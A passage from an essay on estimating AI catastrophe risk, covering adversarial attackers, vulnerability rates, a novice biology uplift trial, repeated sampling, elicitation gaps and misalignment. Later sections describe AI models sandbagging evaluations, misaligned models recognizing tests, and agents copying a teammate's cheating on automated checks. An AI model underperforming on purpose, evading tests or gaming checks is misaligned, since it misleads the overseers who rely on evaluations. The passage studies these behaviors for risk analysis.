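Part of that argument is weak, because any scenario with enough detail has a tiny probability, and a model that adds up all the scenarios will recover the total. The attacker's choice changes how that probability is distributed among the scenarios. Suppose a group could attack any of 100 targets, and an attack would kill 10,000 people at one of them but only 10 at any other. A group that picks at random would kill about 110 people on average, while a group that knows which target is which and wants to kill as many people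 as possible would kill 10,000.

The National Academies committee wanted DHS to build models that start from the terrorists' objectives and work out what they would do. It proposed three models. The first is a decision tree that treats both sides' moves as decisions and only things like the casualties from a release as random. The second has three stages: the government invests in defenses that the attacker can see, the attacker responds, and the government reacts with whatever those investments bought. The third is a game between the two sides with random consequences. The committee also discussed red-teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win.

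The small model's misuse branch, λsh, has the same form as a formula DHS used for protecting infrastructure, threat times vulnerability times consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argues that methods based on it can direct money to the wrong places. One problem is that it multiplies averages and ignores the correlations between them. Suppose attackers strike a building on 10% of days, and its alarm is off on half of all days. An attack succeeds if the alarm is off and fails if it is on. The formula gives a successful attack on 10% × 50% = 5% of days. But attackers who can tell when the alarm is off will strike only then and succeed on 10% of days. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes the alternative Cox favored, a model in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible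 defense before choosing one.

In 2010, Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic methods by arguing that every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows, whether the event is a terrorist's decision or an earthquake. This is the subjectivist view again, and it seems right, though incomplete. Someone who had to bet on whether a terrorist group will attack next year would need a credence and could form one.

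Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to a risk assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who sees the list avoids the top two, because the government will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The two attacks the experts ranked most likely then have a probability of zero. A less confident attacker might instead choose whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed. The top-ranked attack would then happen because it was ranked first, so a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

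Secrecy doesn't remove the difficulty, because attackers can do their own research. Brown and Cox imagine two possible attacks, for example on two port cities. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect one city heavily, which would cut the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which would cut the deaths in either to 200,000.

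If the attacker can learn nothing more, B is the obvious target. Heavy protection for B then leaves 60,000 expected deaths, against 120,000 with light protection for both cities. Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker goes ahead. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, where the chance of success is still 30%. Heavy protection for B now leaves 180,000 expected deaths and light protection for both leaves 144,000, so light protection for both becomes the better plan. The probability of an attack on A has risen from zero to 40%, although the defender has learned nothing new about either city.

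Probability may still be the right tool. Brown and Cox agree that a defender can model what the attacker might learn, and the 40% comes from such a calculation. But they doubt that the defender will usually know what research the attacker can do, so they recommend the defense with the least bad worst case over the range of possible attack probabilities. Ezell objected that simple examples like these don't prove that the alternative methods would work at full scale. That is a fair criticism of the alternatives, but the formula still gets the simple cases wrong.

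In an AI catastrophe model, the rate λ has a definite value only for a given set of defenses and available tools. If a developer adds a filter, some attackers will give up, others will move to a competitor's system, and a few will look for a way around it. If a new system makes an attack easier, people who would never have bothered may try. The analyst doesn't know how attackers respond to such changes. That response is closer to an unknown constant than the rate is, because it can stay the same while the rate changes.

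### When a rate is still a reasonable summary

Insurers can price burglary even though burglars choose their targets, because there are many burglars, they mostly act separately, and one householder's new alarm has no visible effect on the number of burglaries in a city. But the alarm may well send a burglar next door. A citywide rate is therefore a good guide to next year's total claims but a bad guide to what would happen if every household on a street bought an alarm.

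Much cybercrime resembles burglary in this way. A ransomware gang's decisions are deliberate, but thousands of such decisions average out, so an analyst can use a rate to forecast the next few months if defenses and tools stay roughly as they are. To compare two policies, such as releasing an AI system with or without a filter, the analyst needs a separate rate for each, because using the same λ for both assumes that attackers won't notice the difference.

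Averages help much less with a mass-casualty biological attack, because only a handful of groups might have both the intention and the means to carry one out. Whether any such group exists today is a fact that we may not know. In their 2023 report on nuclear risk, the National Academies likewise treat the goals, motivations and capabilities of potential attackers as matters of knowledge, which intelligence agencies can investigate. A Poisson rate describes this situation less well than a few explicit hypotheses about who might be planning what, each with a credence and an account of how the group would respond to defenses.

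Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* reports that critics of the DHS's probabilistic method, who favor models of intelligent adversaries, still see an important role for probabilistic assessment in estimating attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of an attack. That division seems sensible, because whether a bacterial culture survives, for example, does not depend on what anyone has read.

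### Rates that drift

The rate at which software vulnerabilities are published shows that a rate can change quickly even when there is plenty of data on it. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A Poisson count with a mean of 48,150 has a standard deviation of 219, so chance cannot explain the difference. A researcher at VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search code for flaws.

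Forecasters had rightly been unsure of the rate. In February 2026, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, expected about 60,000 flaws for the year but gave a 10% chance of more than 118,000, according to Computer Weekly. In June, its central estimate was still only about 66,000 (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). The central estimates were badly off, but the wide upper range was much more useful because it covered a year like the one that followed.

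It is harder to say whether attacks rose as fast, because the sources differ. VulnCheck finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws in 2026 by mid-November. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a similar share for flaws that people found with AI, with 14 exploited out of 1,061. But Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Cisco's security researchers found a 105% rise in published flaws from a year earlier and a 37% rise in additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws. On that count, the exploited share fell by about a third. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two thirds.

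None of these figures is an attempt rate. The number of published flaws depends partly on how hard people look for them, and attackers may have used an exploited flaw once or ten thousand times. But all three trackers show attackers exploiting more flaws than before. VulnCheck also found that the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. If defenders have less time to install a fix, the success rate may also be changing over time.

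A gamma distribution for a constant rate doesn't account for drift, and pooling more years of data can make the error worse. Each added year increases b and narrows the distribution, until the analyst is nearly certain of a rate that no longer applies. A better model would let the rate change from year to year or give old data less weight. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find the same weakness in the established methods for quantifying cyber risk, whose designers expected human attackers with fairly stable habits. An analyst also can't simply extend the latest trend, since Cisco's researchers expect the surge in published flaws to level off once AI has worked through the old code.

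### Luck, skill and ignorance of the average

Even if 5% of attempts succeed on average, an analyst cannot say whether a particular attempt will succeed. The same attacker may fail on Monday and succeed on Tuesday by luck, attackers differ in skill, and the 5% may be wrong. An analyst who has only the average might treat every attempt as an independent 5% chance, which can be a large error when one attacker tries repeatedly.

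Suppose one attacker in ten has the skill to succeed half the time, and the other nine can never succeed. The average chance of success per attempt is still 5%. Ten attempts by ten attackers picked at random have a 40% chance of producing at least one success, just as they would if everyone had a 5% chance. Ten attempts by a single attacker have only a 10% chance, because that attacker is probably one of the nine who never succeed.

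The table gives the chance that 100 attempts all fail. The expected number of successes is five in every case.

| Who makes the 100 attempts | Every attacker has a 5% chance | One attacker in ten has a 50% chance, the rest none | Every attacker has the same chance, equally likely to be 1% or 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attackers, once each | 0.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| 10 attackers, ten times each | 0.6% | 35% | 18% |

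Differences in skill between attackers matter a great deal when a few attackers try repeatedly, but not when each attacker tries once. Ignorance of the average skill matters equally in both cases, because a mistake about the average applies to every attacker, whereas one attacker's skill affects only that attacker's attempts.

Attacker skill is like the corrosion in Hora's waste drums. It varies across next year's unknown attackers, but if the police are already watching a particular group, that group's skill is a single fact they could investigate.

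Attackers also learn from failure, so their chance of success can change between attempts. Someone who has failed nine times may be more likely than a beginner to succeed on the next attempt, or may be arrested before making it. An AI system that explains what went wrong could help attackers learn more from each failure, in which case the success rate on a first attempt would understate the danger from a persistent attacker.

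### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on the success rate for biological work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. In one group, 76 people could use the internet but not AI, while the other 77 could use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

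The participants worked alone in a real laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no protocols or teaching, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The five tasks together resembled the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing an adeno-associated virus that carried the gene for a fluorescent protein.

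Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated a 1.42-fold benefit on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, including tasks they never finished.

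Low completion rates made the trial much less informative than its designers had hoped. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the rates that actually occurred, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The forecasters' error is a reason for caution about models that get s from expert elicitation, although it comes from one survey about one trial.

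The trial involves luck, differences in skill, and ignorance of the average completion rate. Hong and colleagues chose a statistical model with an individual skill level for each participant because it predicted the data best. In the group without AI, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning did better at cell culture. Four successes in 77 are compatible with a true average completion rate anywhere from about 2% to 13%. A larger trial would narrow that range but would not remove the differences in skill between novices.

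The trial provides evidence about the laboratory part of s for novices working alone. It provides no evidence about how many people would want to build a dangerous virus, which belongs in λ. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks rather than as one project. The results are therefore not estimates of the chance that a real attack would succeed.

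Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, so 5.2% is the share of people who succeeded within eight weeks, not the share of attempts that succeeded. Multiplying it by the number of attempts per attacker would count repeated attempts twice.

The trial ran from June to August 2025, and for most of that time participants used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. The AI available at the end of 2026 is far more capable, and people have had more practice with it. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced AI. The 1.42 is best read as an early measurement of a rate that is probably rising. Even a much larger trial at the time could not have measured any later increase.

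## Dangerous capability as a fixed property or a success rate

The laboratory trial measured what people could do with an AI system's help, but a risk model may also need an input for what the system can do by itself. Evaluators often report this in a sentence such as "the model can exploit this kind of software flaw". That sentence may describe a latent property, which nobody can observe directly but which explains the observed results. On this reading, the answer is already settled, because a language model's weights, the numbers that make it up, stop changing when training ends. The sentence may instead describe a success rate, the share of attempts in which the model exploits the flaw under some set of conditions.

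A plain yes or no is often not enough to describe whether a model can solve a problem, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on another. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, several times for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. One response reached 97 after 1,478 tokens, the word fragments in which language models produce text. Another made a division error and ended with 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was still trying candidates when it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. The model's weights were the same every time, but the software that runs a language model normally picks each token partly at random.

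Success also depends on choices unrelated to the model's weights. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). One benchmark's software stopped every answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the software cut it off before it reached an answer and recorded blanks. When the auditors let the model finish and removed the reasoning before scoring, its score rose by 85.9 percentage points. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes the general point that a capability claim without its test conditions is really a claim about a test configuration.

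Now suppose the evaluators specify the whole setup: the weights, prompt, tools, token limit, randomness setting and scoring rule. The probability p that a run succeeds is then a single number that nobody knows yet, like the bias of coin B, the coin from the drawer. Uncertainty about p is epistemic, while uncertainty about the result of the next run, given p, is aleatory.

The two readings are compatible because a model's weights fix its success rate under each set of conditions, and a test estimates the rate under one set. A risk model requires the rate under the conditions that attackers will create, which may differ from any that have been tested.

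### One sample and many

An attacker who fails once can usually ask again. If one sample succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent once p is given, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

P(at least one success in k samples) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a success rate of p = 2% per sample and k = 100 samples, the chance that every sample fails is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. An evaluator who ran the task only once would have a 98% chance of seeing a failure.

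The formula is right for one task with a known p, but it gives too high a result when p is an average over tasks of varying difficulty. Suppose a model has a 20% chance on each of ten tasks and no chance on ninety others. Its average is also 2%. With 100 samples per task, it will almost certainly solve all ten and none of the ninety, so it solves 10% of the tasks, while the formula gives 87%. The formula overestimates in this way for any k above 1, because each equal increase in p adds less to the chance of at least one success than the one before.

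Results from older models show how much applying an average success rate to every problem can overestimate the gains from repeated sampling. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. If each sample independently had a 0.02% chance of solving any given problem, 10,000 samples would solve about 86%. Repeated sampling still helped considerably. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time fixed 43% in a single attempt.

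Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the slow growth in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* On any single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But averaged over many tasks, the failure rate often follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by about the same factor. They confirmed both patterns on 128 math problems and on 159 harmful requests that people had tried to trick models into answering.

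A simple case shows how the two patterns fit together. If tasks are spread evenly over every value of p from 0 to 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is

∫ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1/(k + 1).

After nine attempts, 10% of the tasks remain unsolved. If every task had p = 50%, only 0.2% would remain. The difference comes from the hardest tasks, because the model soon solves all the others. Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that if the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), the average failure rate after k attempts falls in proportion to k^(−b) for large k. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. One model, Llama 3 8B, complied with every harmful request within the sampling limit. It had no group of requests with success rates near zero, and its failure rate fell faster than any power law.

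An evaluator can use this to forecast success over many attempts from a small number of samples. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit a distribution of p across tasks and average the formula over it. They also take more of their samples from the hardest tasks, which matter most when k is large. Jiang and colleagues used the same kind of distribution and found that it made their predictions more accurate, though they checked only up to ten attempts. Kazdan and colleagues' method assumes that each attempt is independent and has the same p, so its forecast may be too low for a determined attacker who reads an error message and changes the next request.

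More attempts help only if someone can recognize the one that worked. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of a set of math problems with 100 samples per problem, and to 98.4% with 10,000. But when they picked a final answer by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers, the success rate rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. A hacker can simply try a hundred candidate passwords, but someone with a hundred laboratory protocols would need months to find the good one, so the number of attempts that matters for biology may be much smaller than the number of answers a chatbot can produce.

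### When p might be zero

Brown and colleagues also tested the Pythia family of models on the programming problems, and the models solved none of them in 10,000 samples per problem. For any one problem, 10,000 failures show with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.03%, but not that p is zero. As Brown and colleagues note, a model that gives every sequence of tokens some probability would solve every problem with unlimited samples. Saying that a model "can" do a task whose solution can be written down is therefore useful only with a limit on the number of attempts.

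The difference between zero and nearly zero matters when the test is much smaller than the deployment. Suppose an analyst thinks p is equally likely to be 0 or 0.1%, and the model then fails 100 times in a row. A model with p = 0.1% would do that about 90% of the time, so the analyst's credence in 0.1% falls only from 50% to 47.5%. Over 10,000 samples in deployment, a model with p = 0.1% will almost certainly succeed at least once, while a model with p = 0 never will, so the predictive probability of at least one success is about 47.5%.

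### From a small test to a large deployment

A deployed chatbot answers millions of different queries, and each has its own chance of producing something dangerous. If those chances are p₁ to pₙ, the probability that at least one of n answers is dangerous is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

A test of 1,000 queries will probably miss the worst query in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely that query is to produce a dangerous answer. They first measure this probability, p, for each test query, which is informative even if no sampled answer was dangerous. They then extrapolate from how fast p rises among the worst test queries.

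The form of the trend comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest p by a constant factor. Suppose, for illustration, that the worst query in 100 has p = 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. A test with one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find nothing, even though a deployment with 100,000 queries would include one that produces the dangerous answer one time in ten.

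Jones and colleagues tried this on four Claude models with requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the test queries rather than only the worst, were too low 72% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other wordings of the same information.

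Such a forecast involves both kinds of uncertainty. Chance determines which queries people send, while the slope of the trend is an unknown constant, which Jones and colleagues estimate from the ten highest values in the test. They also assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same source. That assumption would fail if attackers adapted to the model or customers found new uses for it.

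### What a weak test leaves unknown

A test with a short prompt, no tools and a small token limit gives a lower bound on what the model could do on the same tasks with better elicitation. Researchers call the difference the elicitation gap. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured part of it at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They gave models from 2025 and early 2026 far more tokens than usual, summaries of earlier work so they could continue past their memory limit, and many chances to submit an answer.

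| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Larger limit | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The models differ widely around these averages, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. McFadyen and colleagues also call their own results a lower bound, because they used simple methods not adapted to any particular benchmark.

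An analyst cannot correct for the gap by adding a fixed number of points. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the newer ones mostly continued to gain from larger budgets. A test that keeps the same token limit may understate each new model by more than the last. But *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger token budget barely helped one model on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench did rise with spending. It also found that on a second security benchmark, the best model used roughly a tenth as many tokens as some weaker ones.

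The gain from repeated attempts also depends on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they did not. Which figure suits a risk model depends on whether the attacker would get such feedback, as someone attempting a break-in often does immediately.

All of this assumes that the model does as well as the test allows. A model might instead sandbag, which *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) defines as strategically underperforming in an evaluation, as distinct from ordinary failure or refusal on safety grounds. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that even without a scheming model, developers could cause sandbagging by accident, for example if a shallow attempt to remove dangerous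 knowledge only suppresses it.

Suppose an analyst gives 60% credence to the model lacking a dangerous skill, 30% to its having the skill and showing it in one sample out of five, and 10% to its having the skill but sandbagging, so that it always fails the tests. After 50 failures, the second hypothesis has almost no credence left. Credence that the model lacks the skill has risen to 86%, and credence in sandbagging to 14%. Another thousand failures would change neither number, because both remaining hypotheses predict them. As with Young's hidden switch, only a different kind of test can tell the two apart. If a method that exposes sandbagging nine times out of ten finds nothing, credence in sandbagging drops from 14% to below 2%.

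Such methods exist, at least for models that researchers have deliberately trained to underperform. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) studied eleven models that did badly unless the prompt contained a password. They shifted one component of each model's internal activity towards the value it has when the model performs honestly. This recovered 94% to 101% of the difference between the sandbagged and honest scores, about as much as retraining does.

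The researchers could calculate that percentage only because they knew the honest score, which nobody knows for a model that began to sandbag without anyone intending it. Le and colleagues also found that the component to adjust depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had produced the behavior. A method's record on models deliberately trained to sandbag may not carry over to other models, so an analyst should be cautious about the "nine times out of ten" in the example.

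### One ability inferred from many tasks

Evaluators can also try to estimate the latent property itself. Item response models, which psychologists developed for exams, do this by giving each test-taker an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. In a common version, the probability of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where *a* measures how sharply the task separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With a = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a task of difficulty 0, a 50% chance on a task of difficulty 1 and a 12% chance on a task of difficulty 3. The evaluator collects results for many models on many tasks and finds the values of θ, a and b that make those results most likely. Here θ is an unknown constant, and each individual result is a matter of chance once θ is given. The evaluator can then predict success on a task that the model has never tried, provided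 that other models have tried it.

The simplest version assumes that one ability accounts for everything. Berriche and colleagues give some support for this. They found that a single underlying dimension explained 95% of the variation in ten models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks. But the models ranged from small specialized ones to GPT-5.4, and differences in general strength across such a wide range are likely to obscure other differences. Within two pairs of tasks with similar content, the models' rankings still differed considerably, largely because the tasks had incompatible scoring rules for partial credit and for alternative names for the right answer. A model that is only average at hacking overall could still be unusually good at the step an attacker finds hardest.

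Item response models also assume that results on different tasks are independent given θ. The software that cut answers off at the line break violates this assumption, because one fault ruins hundreds of answers. An item response model would count them as hundreds of separate failures and produce a very low ability estimate with little uncertainty. Sandbagging has the same effect. If an AI model solves every task in the set, the results cannot show how far its ability extends beyond the hardest one.

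### The hardest task a model can solve

SaferAI's risk models also place tasks on a single scale, but they rest on a stricter assumption than item response models do. Murray and colleagues order the tasks in a benchmark by difficulty and assume that an AI model that solves a hard task will solve all the easier ones. They then use the hardest task the AI model can solve to represent its whole capability, and experts estimate the risk model's inputs from that task.

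SaferAI's two papers give different definitions of the hardest task a model can solve. Murray and colleagues tell their experts that a model can solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten, and that it will mostly fail at anything harder. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes the same input as the hardest task a model can complete in a single-sample test. McFadyen and colleagues offer a rule in between, under which a model can solve a task if it succeeds in at least two of five runs.

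| True success rate on the task | Chance of passing a single-sample test | Chance of passing in at least two of five runs | More than nine in ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 8% | No |
| 50% | 50% | 81% | No |
| 95% | 95% | over 99.9% | Yes |

Once the test conditions are set, whether a model meets the nine-in-ten standard is fixed, but the result of a single-sample test varies from run to run. Such a test also tends to overstate the model's ability, because the hardest success among many tasks is often a lucky one. Suppose five tasks, from easiest to hardest, have success rates of 99%, 95%, 60%, 30% and 10%. By the nine-in-ten standard, the second task is the hardest that the model can solve. With one sample per task, there is a 75% chance that the hardest success will be the third, fourth or fifth.

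If experts estimate the danger using the stricter definition, and modelers then enter the result of a single-sample test, the risk model will usually overstate the risk. But checking the stricter definition takes many trials, because even if a model never fails, an evaluator needs 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that its success rate is above 90%. The stricter definition may also be the wrong one for misuse, since an attacker who can try a hundred times and recognize a success has little need for a model that works nine times out of ten.

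An overall score contains even less information. The SaferAI paper on cyberattacks uses a single task, Labyrinth Linguist, to represent Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% on Cybench. A model could score 55% by always solving the easier tasks and never the harder ones, or by solving every task slightly more than half the time. In the second case, it would not meet the nine-in-ten standard on any task, but it would solve nearly all of them if given ten attempts at each. The paper allows modelers who are unsure of a model's capability to enter a probability distribution over tasks. This is a sensible way to represent ignorance, but it cannot show that the model's success varies from run to run on every task.

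### Doubt about the model and vagueness in the threshold

AI developers often set capability thresholds, which commit them to stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. Jackson and colleagues point out that these thresholds are usually worded qualitatively. For example, a developer may set a threshold at "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons without defining how much uplift is meaningful.

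The trial with novices leaves two separate doubts. Its estimate of a 1.42-fold benefit on a typical task was very uncertain, and a larger trial would reduce that uncertainty. But even if a perfect trial established that the true figure was exactly 1.42, people could still disagree about whether that is "meaningful". No experiment would settle this, because they would already agree on the facts and would still have to decide what the word means.

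A single probability that a model has crossed the threshold can mix uncertainty about the model with ambiguity about what the threshold means. Suppose an analyst gives a 50% credence to a multiplier of 1.2, 30% to 1.5 and 20% to 2.5. If "meaningful" means at least 1.3, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is 50%. If it means at least 2, the probability is 20%. An analyst who considers both meanings reasonable might report 35%, but that number averages over two definitions and is not a credence about the model. Reporting both probabilities is more useful because a regulator can see how much the result depends on the definition.

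A threshold that includes numbers can still be vague. California's SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarize it, covers risks that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Those figures are precise, but people can dispute what "plausibly contribute" means in much the same way as they can dispute "meaningful uplift".

A developer could instead specify a task, the elicitation methods testers may use, and a success rate, such as at least one success in 100 samples after fine-tuning. Any remaining uncertainty would then be about the model, and testing could reduce it. But a precise threshold may measure the wrong thing. Jackson and colleagues caution that benchmarks show whether a capability exists better than they show how likely people are to use it or how much harm would follow.

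## Misalignment as a settled fact with variable behavior

Misalignment, the M of the small model, is about what a model is disposed to do, whereas capability tests measure what it can do when someone tries to make it succeed. Analysts usually give M a single credence, such as 5%. There is a good case for treating M as an unknown constant, because every copy of a trained model runs on the same fixed weights, which produce the same disposition from one day to the next. Either all the copies have a dangerous disposition or none do, and the 5% is the analyst's credence that they all do, not the share of days or copies on which the model is dangerous.

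Developers also reason about M this way. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the main argument was that Anthropic's tests would probably have detected coherent misalignment. This argument depends on there being a fact about the model that a good enough test could find.

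### Before training

An analyst may also need the probability that a model nobody has trained yet will be misaligned. Training involves chance, since a developer usually starts from random weights and feeds in the training examples in a random order. Repeating the run with a different random seed would produce different weights and perhaps a different disposition. The share of runs of the same recipe that would produce a misaligned model, f, is therefore a frequency, although measuring it for a leading model would mean repeating an extremely expensive training run many times.

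Experiments on small models show that models trained on the same data with different random seeds can score nearly the same on ordinary tests but behave very differently in unfamiliar cases. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same examples, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another. On sentences like those in the training data, all 100 versions got between 83.6% and 84.8% right. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. A mistake about grammar isn't misalignment, and BERT is tiny by current standards, so these figures can't be used to estimate f for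 a new chatbot.

Suppose an analyst gives an untrained model a 5% chance of turning out misaligned. The analyst may think that the training recipe produces a misaligned model for 5% of random seeds. Or the analyst may think that the seed makes no difference, and have a 5% credence that the recipe always produces a misaligned model and a 95% credence that it never does. For ten runs with different seeds, the chance of at least one misaligned model is about 40% in the first case and 5% in the second.

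The two cases also differ in how much finding one misaligned model changes the probability that the next is misaligned. If f is known to be 5%, the probability stays at 5%. If the recipe determines whether every model is misaligned, it rises to 100%. Real recipes probably fall between these cases, because every run shares the same data and reward scheme. An analyst might, for instance, have a 10% credence that f is 50% and a 90% credence that it is zero. The probability for the first run is still 5%, but finding that model misaligned would raise the probability for the next to 50%.

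When training ends, the part of the 5% that came from the seed becomes ignorance about a settled fact, though the probability stays the same. The same change occurs in the National Research Council panel's example of a bet on a coin just before and just after the toss.

Developers test models before release, so the released model isn't a random draw from the training runs. If five of 100 runs produce a misaligned model, and a test catches four of those five without rejecting any good model, one of the 96 models that pass is misaligned, or about 1%. If the test catches only one of the five because misaligned models tend to recognize it, four of the 99 that pass are misaligned, or about 4%.

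### Further training

More training produces new weights and so a new unknown constant, M′. It is correlated with the old one because the new weights start from the old ones. Say the analyst has a 10% credence that the original model is misaligned. Safety training leaves a misaligned model misaligned 30% of the time, and makes a good model misaligned 1% of the time (all invented figures). Then

P(M′ = 1) = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 3.9%.

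If someone later proves that the original model was misaligned, the probability for the new one rises to 30%. Evidence that the original was aligned would lower it to 1%.

M is defined as a fact about the weights, so a new filter or a new set of standing instructions doesn't change it. But a deployed system may also keep notes or a long memory, which can change its behavior without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave teams of AI agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Some agents saw that a teammate had cheated to pass an automated check and that the work had been accepted. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those agents cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen only an empty record. For a system with a long memory, it is simplest to treat the weights as constant and the memory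 as part of the situation.

### Disposition and situation

Let D stand for everything about the weights that affects how the model acts. Let x be the situation, which includes the instructions, the tools, the memory and whatever the model has found out so far. Training settles D once. Each time the model then acts,

P(harmful action | D, x) = r(D, x).

The value of r can lie between 0 and 1 because the software picks tokens partly at random. If all that matters about D is whether the model is misaligned, the analyst's predictive probability is

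P(harmful action | x) = m × r(1, x) + (1 − m) × r(0, x),

where r(1, x) is the rate for a misaligned model and r(0, x) the rate for one that isn't.

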